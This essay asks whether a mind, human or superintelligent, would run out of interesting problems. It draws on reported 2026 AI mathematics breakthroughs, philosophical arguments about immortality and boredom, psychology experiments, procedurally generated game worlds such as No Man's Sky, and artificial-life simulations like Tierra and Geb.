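In 2026 AI systems began to solve open mathematical problems far faster than mathematicians had. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases.

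On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that a single unreleased model produced them after the company gave it about 4,000 open problems, using an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about problems for which even a good approximate answer is hard to find. Aaronson wrote in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

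Later that month, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central problems, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had solved its three-dimensional case only in 2025.

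On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof took 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

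Two weeks later, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The company's papers construct "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026).

Some of these results use up problems in the way Yudkowsky describes. One proof settled local smoothing, restriction and Kakeya together. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. Many earlier papers had assumed one of these hypotheses to derive their results, and those results are now theorems.

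People also misjudged how far away the solutions were. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of 2026. Similar guesses about when mathematics will run out of good problems probably deserve little trust.

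### Whether new problems replaced the old ones

Whether problems run out depends on how many good new ones each solution produces. Suppose mathematicians start with S problems, and that each solution leads on average to b new ones that are worth solving. If b is less than 1, the expected total is

S + bS + b²S + … = S / (1 − b)

If a mind started with 4,000 problems and each one it solved led to an average of b new ones, the total would be 8,000 for a b of 0.5 and 40,000 for a b of 0.9. If b were more than 1, the expected supply would keep growing. Solving problems faster would use up a limited supply sooner, but it wouldn't change the total unless the faster method also changed b.

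Work on the unit-distance problem produced several new problems. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (2026) explains that Erdős expected the number of unit-distance pairs among n points to grow barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with about n^(1+ε) pairs, with ε only about 10^−38. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved this to n^1.014, and later work raised the exponent to about 1.034. The best upper limit was still n^(4/3), so mathematicians had a new gap between the exponents to close. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that within a week, other researchers had used the model's technique to disprove another major conjecture.

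Other solutions also led to further questions. After OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved the stronger result that a calm fluid obeying the equations can reach infinite speed with no outside force. In October OpenAI also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. That question is now open again, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The discovery of exotic spheres also raises the question of how to classify them.

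A few well-known examples can't show that b is more than 1 for mathematics as a whole, and some people expect it to fall. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that good conjectures are a limited resource. Mathematicians replenished them while struggling with old ones, which gave them a sense of what to ask next. If a machine goes straight to the answer, people may lose this source of new questions.

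In The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), Jordana Cepelewicz, the maths editor of Quanta Magazine, makes a similar point about the detours people take on the way to a solution. The article also reports that researchers have stopped listing open conjectures at the end of their papers so that bots can't collect them. That makes new problems harder to find, but it doesn't mean there are fewer.

The argument about struggle applies better to people than to a superintelligence, which would explore side questions of its own. OpenAI published its model's internal reasoning for only ten of the October papers, so outsiders cannot tell how many promising questions the model noticed but did not pursue. The model also appears to have worked on most problems separately. If so, the October release did not test whether an AI that kept building on its own discoveries would find more to do.

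Mathematicians disagree about what remains for them to do. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, told colleagues that all his avenues of research were gone. François Charles, who heads the mathematics department at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, is not pessimistic about the science and thinks mathematicians should become more ambitious. Vanguard's *AI challenges Mathematics by solving the unsolvable* (2026) quotes both. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians in July 2026. Even those who thought AI might surpass people at every mathematical task rejected the idea that it would "solve" mathematics, because they value much more than answers to open problems.

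One thing they value is understanding, and solved problems can still provide a great deal of it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says it has been very hard to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge conceded he was not yet expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude had worked out. Others soon cut the proof to 300,000 lines of Lean, and then to 76,000, and leading mathematicians have begun to understand it. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore still very interesting to people, in the sense that they can learn much from it, even though nobody doubts the answer any more.

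How much mathematicians learn from the proof will depend on how much of it is new. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, but he thinks the November proof uses completely different ingredients. Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of that proof is new theory and how much is existing technique. If most of it is existing technique, mathematicians will have gained fewer deep insights from it than people expected.

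In October Zvi wrote that nobody could yet show that AI was better than people at making conjectures, though he expected that to change soon. A mind that was good at solving problems but poor at posing them would depend on others for new problems. It might also get new questions from experiments. Defector points out that physicists need experiments to choose between equally consistent theories, and reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens of AI output without finding a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

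## Thought experiments about endless lives, and studies of human boredom

Even an endless supply of good problems might not hold a mind's attention. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, quoted in *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014), imagines someone who has done mathematics for perhaps a million years. She meets a problem she has never solved, and she no longer cares. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this would happen to anyone who lived long enough. Psychologists, by contrast, usually study boredom over minutes or hours.

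### The Makropulos argument

In a play by Karel Čapek, a court physician gives his daughter, Elina Makropulos, an elixir that stops her from ageing. Three centuries later she finds everything joyless, refuses a second dose, and dies. In a 1973 essay, the philosopher Bernard Williams used her story to argue that any endless human life would become intolerably boring, even in good circumstances.

Williams begins by distinguishing conditional desires from categorical ones. Someone who expects to stay alive will want food, shelter and painkillers, but she could want all of these and not mind whether she wakes up tomorrow. These desires are conditional on her staying alive. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a novel or see her daughter grow up, gives her a reason to stay alive. Williams thinks that without any categorical desires, she would have no reason to go on.

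He then presents a dilemma.

1. Suppose that Elina's character stays the same. Only certain kinds of experience can matter to a person with that character, and in three centuries she has had them all. Her categorical desires run out, and she becomes bored.
2. Suppose that her character changes, so that she keeps acquiring new desires. The woman who first drank the elixir then has little reason to want this future, because it may satisfy nothing that she cares about.

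The second half of the dilemma can hold even if the later Elina is the same person. A nun might accept that she would still be herself in 500 years, as an atheist and a banker, and yet see nothing in the banker's life to look forward to.

Williams also considered a life of pure intellectual inquiry, which might seem to escape the problem because it keeps raising new questions. He replied that someone permanently lost in thought would have lost herself, so it would be hard to see why this future was hers in particular. The philosopher John Martin Fischer answers that people lose themselves in an activity only in the sense that they stop thinking about themselves. That seems right, since a chess player who forgets the time is still the person playing the game.

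### Pleasures that come back

In a 1994 essay, which appeared in Polish as *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* (2016), Fischer objects mainly that Williams holds endless lives to a higher standard than ordinary ones. Williams wants a guarantee that boredom could never arise, but most people think a life with long dull stretches is well worth living. An endless life also doesn't have to consist of one activity.

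Fischer then divides pleasures into those that exhaust themselves and those that people can repeat. A woman who is afraid of heights might climb Mount Whitney to prove that she can, feel deeply satisfied, and never want to climb it again. Fischer, by contrast, expects to keep enjoying Bach's second partita for solo violin as long as he spaces out the performances. He would tire even of lobster if he ate it three times a day. He also describes a traveller, André, who had loved goose liver since his childhood in Hungary. When André found a superb version in a small Swiss town, he stayed for three more days and ordered it every evening.

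Fischer answers the other half of the dilemma by arguing that people already expect their characters to change. Someone who thrives in Manhattan may foresee a time when she will prefer warmth and quiet, and she doesn't think death would be better. Fischer thinks she can look forward to having new values if she will reach them by reflecting on her experience, but not if somebody will brainwash her into them.

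Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin add projects that concern the outside world, such as curing diseases or reading good novels. New diseases and novels keep appearing. They suspect that pessimists picture life's projects as the books in a large but finite library, which an immortal reader would eventually finish. They allow that this picture may fit the fundamental truths of science. If physicists completed a theory of everything, there might be nothing new to learn at that level, although people could still apply the theory to practical problems. This concession matters a lot for a mind that mainly wants to understand nature.

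There is some evidence that people underrate repetition. *Enjoy It Again* (2019), by the psychologist Ed O'Brien, reports seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first three, people visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. Those who repeated the experience enjoyed it more than the others had predicted, even when they enjoyed it less than the first time. The later studies suggest that this was mainly because people noticed things they had missed, especially in complex material. This may help Fischer less than it first appears to, because a visitor who returned often enough would eventually run out of details to notice.

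Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, use the psychology of boredom to give a different reply. They distinguish situational boredom, a reaction to particular circumstances such as a slow queue, from habitual boredom, a lasting failure to take an interest in things. Williams needs to show that an immortal would develop something like habitual boredom, but repetition most obviously causes the situational kind, which can end when the circumstances change. Elpidorou's *The Good of Boredom* reviews studies in which people who become bored easily also tend to report more depression, anxiety, anger and loneliness. These people are bored within an ordinary lifespan, so they are very unlikely to have run out of things to do.

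These findings show that people can become chronically bored without exhausting their interests. Exhausting them might still be harmful, though, and psychologists can't study anyone who has lived for centuries.

### A stronger version of Williams

Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, defends Williams against the charge of double standards by distinguishing fleeting boredom from insurmountable boredom. A mathematician who has had enough after seven hours of work will probably enjoy it again tomorrow, because nothing about mathematics has changed. If her boredom were insurmountable and overall, she would be correctly perceiving that nothing was left that could interest her. Fleeting boredom is common in ordinary lives and doesn't make them worse. Williams worries about insurmountable boredom, which has far more time to develop in an endless life.

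Gorman also has a better argument for why a person's interests might run out. The world may offer infinitely many pursuits, but a person can adopt only those that connect with who she already is, and there may be finitely many of those. Taking up a hobby just because she needs one wouldn't solve the problem. Gorman compares an interest of that kind to a passenger's interest in finding her seat on a flight to London. The passenger cares about the seat only because she wants to get to London, and it would not give her a reason to live.

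On this account, pleasure alone is not enough to prevent boredom, because boredom comes from a lack of interest. Gorman discusses a musician who wants to master every instrument and invents new ones to keep going. A guitar with twice as many strings might challenge her, but a trumpet with a slightly longer bell probably would not, and an infinite series of such trumpets would soon bore her.

Yet Gorman thinks that some desires might last forever, such as the desire to paint one's best picture yet, which returns as soon as it is satisfied. The statistics of records suggest that an artist would satisfy this desire less and less often unless her skill improved. If she painted one picture a day, and their quality varied at random while her skill stayed the same, she should produce six or seven personal bests in her first year (counting the first picture), but only about nine more in the following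 9,999 years. To succeed more often, she would have to keep getting better, and whether she could do so forever would depend on whether her skill had a ceiling.

Gorman's other example is the desire to do one good deed a day, which stays interesting because people's needs keep changing. The example would work less well if machines had already met those needs.

Curiosity might also keep an immortal engaged. Tanyi and Karlander's *Immortal Curiosity* (2013) accepts that an immortal's character must stay constant but argues that Williams overlooked this basic human trait. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) finds it hard to picture a scientist ever exhausting her desire to discover the workings of the universe. But what people can picture is a poor guide here, since in 2026 even leading mathematicians misjudged how soon the great open problems would be solved.

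Gorman concludes that some people could enjoy an endless life, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them, because a person would have to live for a very long time to find out. The possible loss and the possible gain are both infinite. The bet looks less alarming if a person can choose to stop living, as Elina did when she stopped taking the elixir.

### Peer's table legs

In a passage from Greg Egan's *Permutation City* that Yudkowsky quotes in *Complex Novelty*, the character Peer escapes boredom in a way that Elina couldn't. A program called his exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals, and he finds each one completely absorbing. He has filled a warehouse with 162,329 table legs (Chace's review calls them chair legs) and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that, he read all the higher mathematics in the library and proved several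 new results in group theory. Earlier still, he wrote more than 300 comic operas and spent 67 years studying the human brain.

Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. He writes that the latest table leg teaches Peer nothing new, and that a mind that changes so little is scarcely experiencing time. If Peer may edit himself to love carving, he might as well edit himself to love noughts and crosses. Yudkowsky also takes the passage to imply that there was nothing better left to do after some mathematics, some operas and the riddle of consciousness.

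Several of Yudkowsky's readers defended Peer. One pointed out that the exoself seems to choose tasks at random, so the table legs may have followed the operas by chance. This fits the passage better than Yudkowsky's reading does, so Peer's workshop gives little evidence about whether worthwhile activities run out, though the random choice doesn't make the carving itself more instructive.

Another reader suggested that something unexpected, such as a creature living in the wood, might turn up on the 89,402nd leg and force Peer to rethink his theory of table legs. A long series of similar things, such as a billion barren planets, can contain a rare surprise. But Peer lives in a simulation, so an insect would probably appear only if somebody had written a rule that produced it. A third reader asked for respect for the pleasure of making things, without people having to justify every action by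 what it teaches. That is a disagreement about what makes a life good, and counting the things left to learn can't settle it.

Peer's routine resembles the advice of a character in Kierkegaard's *Either/Or*, which Fischer discusses. The character lives for pleasure and recommends rotating one's amusements as a farmer rotates crops. He is still bored, but Peer is not, because Peer's exoself changes what he wants as well as what he does.

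This also lets Peer pass Gorman's test. Unlike someone who chose a hobby out of desperation, he doesn't carve to avoid boredom. His love of carving feels as genuine to him as any other. He does less well by Fischer's standard, because a random program replaced his love of opera and he did not outgrow it through reflection. Even if he agreed to the arrangement at the start, he didn't know what tastes he would be given.

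### Shakespeare, tea and the kaleidoscope

In the "solved world" of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, human nature is fully malleable, so everyone could do what Peer does. Hammerton's 2024 review cautions that the book explores many ideas without defending a single thesis and hedges on several key questions.

In a passage quoted in the blog Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom compares the works of Shakespeare with a cup of tea. He allows that a person might use up what is interesting in Shakespeare after a few decades of study. A cup of tea never offered any deep insight, but its value is renewable. He suggests that the 162,330th cup, drunk on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as the one she drank a century earlier.

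Bostrom's example separates engagement from interest more clearly than Fischer's partita does, because nobody expects to learn anything from the 162,330th cup of tea, while a listener might still discover something in Bach. A superintelligence with some pleasure of this kind could stay content for as long as its energy lasted, but it would have no reason to explore, since more galaxies would only provide more of the same pleasure.

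According to the *Book Review*, Bostrom isn't sure whether a person who lived for a billion years would exhaust all possible art. If she did, he suggests, she could change what she finds interesting and learn to appreciate finer distinctions. How much this helps depends on whether those distinctions are real. A wine taster who learns to tell two neighbouring vineyards apart has discovered a real pattern, but one who edits herself to be thrilled by an imagined difference between two identical bottles has only changed her own reactions, as Peer did.

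Bostrom also considers a life in which no further growth is possible. He compares it to a living kaleidoscope, with patterns that keep changing according to fixed rules and within fixed bounds. Such a life would stay the same at one level but have "inexhaustible richness and novelty at other levels". Someone who understands the mirrors of an ordinary kaleidoscope and has seen a few hundred patterns will learn almost nothing from the next one, even though it is new. But chess also has fixed rules and a fixed board, and people have kept learning from it for centuries. Whether such a life would be boring therefore depends on how much there is to discover in the consequences of its rules.

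In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom also asks whether life is most interesting in early childhood, when a toy xylophone can be a revelation. Adults learn less in proportion to what they already know, though they understand far more. Over a long life, it makes a great difference whether learning is measured as a percentage or as an amount. A person who learned the same amount every year would double her knowledge in the second year but add only about 1% in the hundredth. Bostrom's prediction that interestingness will decline soon after superintelligence arrives raises a similar problem, since a civilisation could keep making discoveries that were small only by comparison with its earlier ones.

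For people who would miss having something to do, Bostrom proposes "artificial purpose", in which AI designs tasks that stretch their enhanced abilities. The *Book Review* takes the idea further, suggesting that a bored utopian could live for a while as Napoleon in a simulation, with only a vague memory of her earlier life or none.

### What bores people in experiments

Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli (2022) acknowledge in *Same Same but Different* that psychologists struggle to agree on exactly what boredom is. In most experiments, researchers ask people how bored they feel or watch what they do to escape boredom.

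In *Just Think* (2014), one of the best-known studies of human boredom, Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone in a bare room for 15 minutes, where they could only think or press a button to give themselves an electric shock. All had felt the shock beforehand. Of the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid another, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times. Farsight's *Bored of the future* brings the study into a discussion of radically longer lives.

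The result is striking but easy to overstate, since more than half of the 42 participants never shocked themselves. In earlier studies in the series, about half of the participants rated their enjoyment of the thinking period above the midpoint of the scale. The shocks also fit poorly with the idea that bored people are looking for something to learn. The participants already knew what the shock felt like, so some people seem to want something to happen whether or not it teaches them anything.

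*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana et al., 2016) describes three experiments that varied how much useful information a task offered. People reported more boredom when the task offered little, and those who were more bored explored more. This fits the view that boredom prompts learners to look elsewhere, although the correlation does not prove that boredom causes exploration.

Ten and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Monitor Learning Progress in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, tested whether people choose activities by how fast they are improving at them. Nearly 400 participants could switch freely between four guessing games for 250 rounds. Three games had learnable rules of differing difficulty, and the fourth was random. The mathematical models that best fitted people's choices combined their current success rate, which they used to avoid games that were too easy, with their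 recent improvement. Schmidhuber's theory rewards something close to recent improvement, so it describes at least part of how people behave.

Having more choice can also make boredom worse. In *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (2024), Katy Tam and Michael Inzlicht report seven experiments with 1,223 participants. In one, people watched a single video for ten minutes, and on another occasion spent ten minutes switching freely among seven videos. They had expected switching to relieve boredom, but it left them more bored. The results were less clear for online articles and for people outside universities. Still, the video experiments suggest that people may get less from a large supply of new material if they never stay with any of it long enough to become absorbed.

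### What carries over to a mind that can edit itself

Williams's argument depends on several claims about human beings, and each may fare differently for a superintelligence.

Some machines could easily meet his requirement that a life have categorical desires. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker, for instance, would always have a reason to continue, because it could always make one more paperclip. The argument is more relevant to a superintelligence that valued discovery for its own sake.

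The claim that interests run out applies fairly well to a superintelligence, since any learner that remembers its insights has fewer left to discover. But Gorman's argument that each individual has only a finite set of possible interests relies on human psychology. A superintelligence might have a much wider or much narrower range of interests than any person, depending on how its makers built it.

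Some philosophers also worry that an immortal might still care about her projects but never get round to them, because there would always be time later. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call this motivation-boredom, and reply that stopping ageing and disease would not stop accidents. By one estimate, a person who could die only by accident or violence would live 5,775 years on average. A superintelligence with backup copies in many places might be much harder to kill. It would still have a deadline if its energy was finite, because it could not use wasted energy for anything else.

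The experiments apply only partly to machines. Any learner with limited time has reason to leave tasks at which it has stopped improving, so something like the strategy that Ten and colleagues found would make sense for a machine too. But there is no similar reason to think a machine would mind sitting in an empty room, and an AI with no dislike of inactivity could just wait.

For a mind that can edit itself, the weakest step in the argument is from running out of interests to feeling bored, because such a mind could delete the feeling. But it would then lose the push to try something else. In the University of Louisville's *Philosophy of the blasé*, Elpidorou gives the example of George W. Bush, who took up painting because he was bored. A superintelligence that removed its boredom and put nothing in its place might carry on with something it had mastered and never look for anything better.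 It could avoid this, without any unpleasant feeling, by monitoring how fast it learned and moving on when its learning slowed.

A superintelligence would gain new interests by changing its character, but the second half of Williams's dilemma may apply to it more strongly than to people. Human values drift whether or not anyone approves, while a superintelligence that could control its own values would presumably judge each change by what it wanted at the time, and might refuse to become a mind that wanted something else. It could more easily accept changes that left its final goals alone, such as developing an interest in a new branch of mathematics.

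A superintelligence that erased a proof from its memory could really discover it again, which it could not do by editing only its feelings. Gorman doubts that this would satisfy everyone, because an intelligent immortal would realise that she had probably done it all before, and her new enthusiasm might then seem futile. Each cycle would also leave the superintelligence knowing no more than before, as happens with Mittal and Gupta's forgetful agent. But a superintelligence that valued the experience of discovery more than accumulated knowledge might not mind. It would also not need a larger universe, because it could keep rediscovering the same things.

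## Experiments with simulated worlds

Simulated worlds offer the closest thing to a direct test of whether a larger world contains more novelty. A designer can enlarge a simulated world without changing its rules and see whether new kinds of things keep appearing, which astronomers can't do with the real universe. Some video games already contain more planets than anyone could visit, and millions of people have explored them. Artificial life researchers build much smaller worlds in which programs reproduce and evolve.

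### Eighteen quintillion planets

*No Man's Sky*, a space exploration game that the studio Hello Games released in 2016, began with 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 (2^64) planets. Visiting each for one second would take 585 billion years, according to PlayStation Blog's *41 Amazing Things About No Man’s Sky* (2015). The game uses a technique called procedural generation, in which the player's console creates each planet from a set of mathematical rules when she arrives, discards it when she leaves, and recreates exactly the same planet if she returns.

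Hello Games made most of the planets in No Man's Sky barren on purpose. Nobody could inspect them all, so the studio used bots to collect short animated images, which staff looked through to check that the universe was varied.

Not every player found the game interesting. A critic writing for Game Developer called it repetitive and said its quintillions of worlds were not unique in any way that mattered. Video Games Chronicle's *‘I am truly grateful’* (2026) describes a mixed reception at launch but attributes it to missing features.

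The game designer Kate Compton calls the fault that the critic found the problem of 10,000 bowls of oatmeal. *Bowls of Oatmeal and Text Generation* (Short, 2016) quotes a reader's comment explaining that it is easy to pour 10,000 bowls of plain oatmeal with every oat in a different position, so that each bowl is unique, but very hard to make anyone care about the differences. It is similarly hard to make anyone care how the boulders differ across a billion barren planets.

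*Practical procedural generation (for everyone!)* (Cross, 2017) reports a talk in which Compton distinguished objects that are mathematically unique from objects that players can tell apart. Her test was whether anybody would write fan fiction about the object. Compton had worked on *Spore*, another game with generated planets. She looked through as many planets as she could and listed the good ones, which was quicker than writing a program that made only good planets.

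### Why oatmeal is cheap

Rabii and Cook (2023), in *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, use algorithmic information to explain why designers so often end up with oatmeal. Suppose a generator is a program G that takes an input of fixed length and turns every input into a different output. Let N be the number of possible outputs, |G| the length of the program in bits, and K\* the algorithmic information in the most complex output. Then

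log₂ N ≤ K\* ≤ |G| + log₂ N

The upper limit holds because anyone can reproduce an output by running G on the right input, which is only log₂ N bits long. The lower limit holds because there are too few short programs to produce all N outputs, as with random strings.

If a 64-bit number is enough to identify any planet in *No Man's Sky*, then a newly generated planet contains at most 64 bits of information beyond the game's code. Doubling the number of planets would raise that limit by one bit.

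A designer who wants more complex planets can write more code, which means working out how coastlines form or how villages are laid out. She can also let the program combine its existing parts in more ways, which is much less work. But each extra bit of complexity she gains this way doubles the number of possible outputs, and most of them will be noisy variations on what she already had. The designers of *Minecraft*, a building game set in generated landscapes, wrote new code when they added villages. The game had at most 2^64 possible worlds before and after the change, but the later worlds had more in them.

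A short program can still produce a surprising world, as the Game of Life does, because the theorem limits information rather than interest. Rabii and Cook also use code length as a stand-in for the designer's knowledge, which is reasonable but only an analogy.

Designers have found other ways to avoid generating content that all seems the same. Boris the Brave (2026) recommends taking content out of a generator rather than adding more. Short argues that players soon ignore purely decorative variety, but that differences hold their attention when they affect what a player can do. In the card game *Dominion*, her example, a card that is useless in one game can win another because of the cards around it. Every new card changes the value of the old ones, but another barren planet has no such effect on the planets before it.

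### What ten years of updates added

Hello Games had released 40 major updates to No Man's Sky by the game's tenth anniversary in August 2026. PlayStation Blog's *New No Man’s Sky trailer details the new Visions expansion* (2018) describes an early update that added new types of planet and brought millions of dead planets to life.

Hello Games' *Worlds Part II* (2025) announced trillions of new planets, but even ten trillion would have increased the game's total by less than one part in a million. The update's main additions were new rules, including a terrain system with much larger mountains, oceans several kilometres deep, and gas giants ten times the size of any earlier planet. Hello Games' *Cosmos* (2026) gave players wrecks to salvage, space stations to own and alliances to found. *With No Man's Sky's fifth major update this year* (Bailey, 2026) reports that a further update in October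 let players fly directly to neighbouring stars.

Sean Murray, the head of the studio that made No Man's Sky, wrote in an anniversary letter that players had spent hundreds of millions of hours in the game and explored less than 1% of its planets. The true share was far below 1%, because even a billion hours spent visiting a new planet every second would cover only about 0.00002% of them.

Murray also wrote in his letter, which Video Games Chronicle printed in full, that player numbers in 2026 were the highest since launch. The number of planets had changed by only a small percentage, so something else must have brought people in. New kinds of things to see and do are a likely explanation, but the game had also come out on several more consoles, and the updates were free.

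Size may still have contributed to the game's appeal. In PlayStation Blog's *No Man’s Sky’s latest update introduces billions of new stars*, Hello Games says that one of the main reasons people play is the feeling of landing on a planet where nobody has ever been. A universe with only a thousand planets could not have given that feeling to millions of players. Visitors can enjoy being first even if the planet teaches them nothing, so more space can provide this kind of engagement, at least to minds that care about being first.

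### Worlds that evolve

In a procedurally generated game, each planet follows directly from rules that somebody wrote. In an artificial life simulation, what can exist at one moment also depends on what survived before it.

The ecologist Thomas Ray built one of the first such worlds, Tierra, around 1990. Its organisms are short computer programs that share one block of memory. Each program copies itself, mutations alter some of the copies, and the system deletes old programs to make room. Ray started with a program of 80 instructions, and evolution produced parasites of about 45, which had lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. But Tierra eventually peters out, according to *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021).

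Avida, a successor from the 1990s, gives each program its own memory and processor on a grid. Programs can get extra running time by performing logical operations on numbers, so evolution favours those that develop this ability. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports that both worlds produced a rich diversity of organisms at first but gradually stopped producing new ones, whereas life on Earth seems to have kept producing new forms for four billion years.

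One possible reason is that the designers fixed the set of possible actions in advance. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) makes this criticism of Echo, another world from the same period, in which agents could fight, trade and mate but could never evolve an action that the designer had left out. A larger Echo would have had more agents but the same set of possible actions.

Another possible reason is that these worlds were too small. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that the Earth may have about 10^12 species of microbe alone. Comparing Tierra with the Earth can't separate the two explanations, because the Earth is bigger and also has different rules. To separate them, researchers would need to run an experiment that changes only the size of the world.

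### Does a bigger world evolve more complex inhabitants?

Channon (2019), in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, describes such an experiment in Geb, a flat, square world. Its agents move around and interact under the control of small neural networks, which develop according to each agent's genes. The agents succeed or fail through their interactions, without a score or goal set by Channon, so the best strategy changes as the others evolve. Agents have evolved to follow, fight, flee from and mimic one another.

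Geb was already unusual because it had passed a statistical test for endless evolution. Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard had devised the test in the 1990s, and it works roughly as follows:

1. Give every gene, or other component, a counter that goes up for as long as the gene survives.
2. Run a "shadow" copy of the world in which survival is a matter of chance. This shows how long a useless gene might last by luck.
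3. Count a gene as a successful novelty only if it outlasts the luck threshold.
4. Call the evolution unbounded if successful novelties keep arriving and the total on the counters keeps growing.

The fossil record passed the test, but Bedau and his co-authors suspected that no artificial world of the time would. Channon reported in 2001 that Geb was the first to pass, and then looked for faults in the test. One fault is that the shadow can drift by chance away from the world being tested, which makes the comparison unreliable. The improved version resets the shadow to an exact copy of that world after every measurement. Geb passed that version too, and in 2019 it was still the only artificial system that had.

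Passing the test shows that useful new genes keep arriving, but not that the agents become more complex. Channon therefore varied two limits. The world measured 10, 20, 40 or 80 squares on each side, which limited the population to 100, 400, 1,600 or 6,400 agents, and each agent could have at most 20, 40, 80 or 160 neurons. He ran every combination 20 times, for 320 runs in all. Some runs took years and included billions of births. He measured an agent's complexity by counting the different genes that helped build its neural network, and he recorded the highest count in the population.

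When he enlarged only the world or raised only the limit on neurons, complexity rose and then levelled off. When he raised both together, complexity kept increasing across the whole range he tested, but only as the logarithm of the maximum population or the maximum number of neurons, whichever was lower.

Under logarithmic growth, each doubling adds the same amount. As Channon raised both limits together, the neuron limit, which was always the lower, doubled three times. If the pattern continued, raising both limits another millionfold, or about 20 doublings, would add less than seven times what those three doublings added. But three doublings are little evidence for such a forecast, and a different world might behave differently.

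The result suggests that extra room adds little to the complexity of inhabitants whose minds can't grow. If something similar held for a superintelligence, it would benefit more from a larger territory if it also enlarged itself, though the benefit could still grow very slowly. But Channon measured only the most complex individual. A larger world might contain a greater variety of agents even if none was more complex than before.

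### Growth without redesign

Every real computer has limited memory, so no experiment can demonstrate unlimited growth. The computer scientist David Ackley proposed a more practical standard, which he called indefinite scalability. A system meets it if it can keep growing "without requiring substantial re-engineering". Whenever it reaches a limit, adding memory or space should let it grow further. Geb met that standard as far as Channon could test it.

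Ackley's own designs consist of identical tiles that communicate only with their neighbours, so anyone can add more tiles without slowing the rest. The real universe is similar in that it has the same laws everywhere, no central clock, and a limit on how fast one region can affect another.

Packard and colleagues explain that the capacity for complexity of a world of this kind should grow in proportion to its volume and lifetime. If so, a world with twice as much space would have room for twice as much complexity, but the second half might still hold the same kinds of things as the first. They describe a very simple evolutionary system by Arend Hintze that produces new entities forever, all different but statistically alike.

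Small worlds seem to hold evolution back. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites Channon's experiment as evidence that computing power partly limits artificial life. Tierra and Avida might therefore have lasted longer on bigger machines, but a bigger machine would not have added to Echo's list of actions.

Simulated worlds can get beyond a fixed set of possibilities if their inhabitants combine into larger units. In Hiroki Sayama's *Hash Chemistry*, a mathematical function assigns a fitness score to any single particle and to any cluster of neighbouring particles. Clusters can therefore compete as individuals, which greatly increases the number of possible competitors. Something similar happened on Earth when cells joined to form animals and plants. Even so, Packard and colleagues concluded in 2019 that no artificial world came close to producing as much novelty as the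 Earth's biosphere, and that nobody understood the causes well enough to build one that did.

### Using AI to find worlds worth watching

In 2017 Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Lisa Soros called open-endedness a grand challenge, and *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata* (2023) repeats that description. Most artificial worlds had stopped being interesting to watch long before their computers could no longer run them, and people had to look for better ones by trying out rules by hand.

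AI offers a faster way to search. Hughes and colleagues argue that large models trained on human data can do two of the necessary jobs, producing sensible variations on an existing design and judging which ones people would find interesting.

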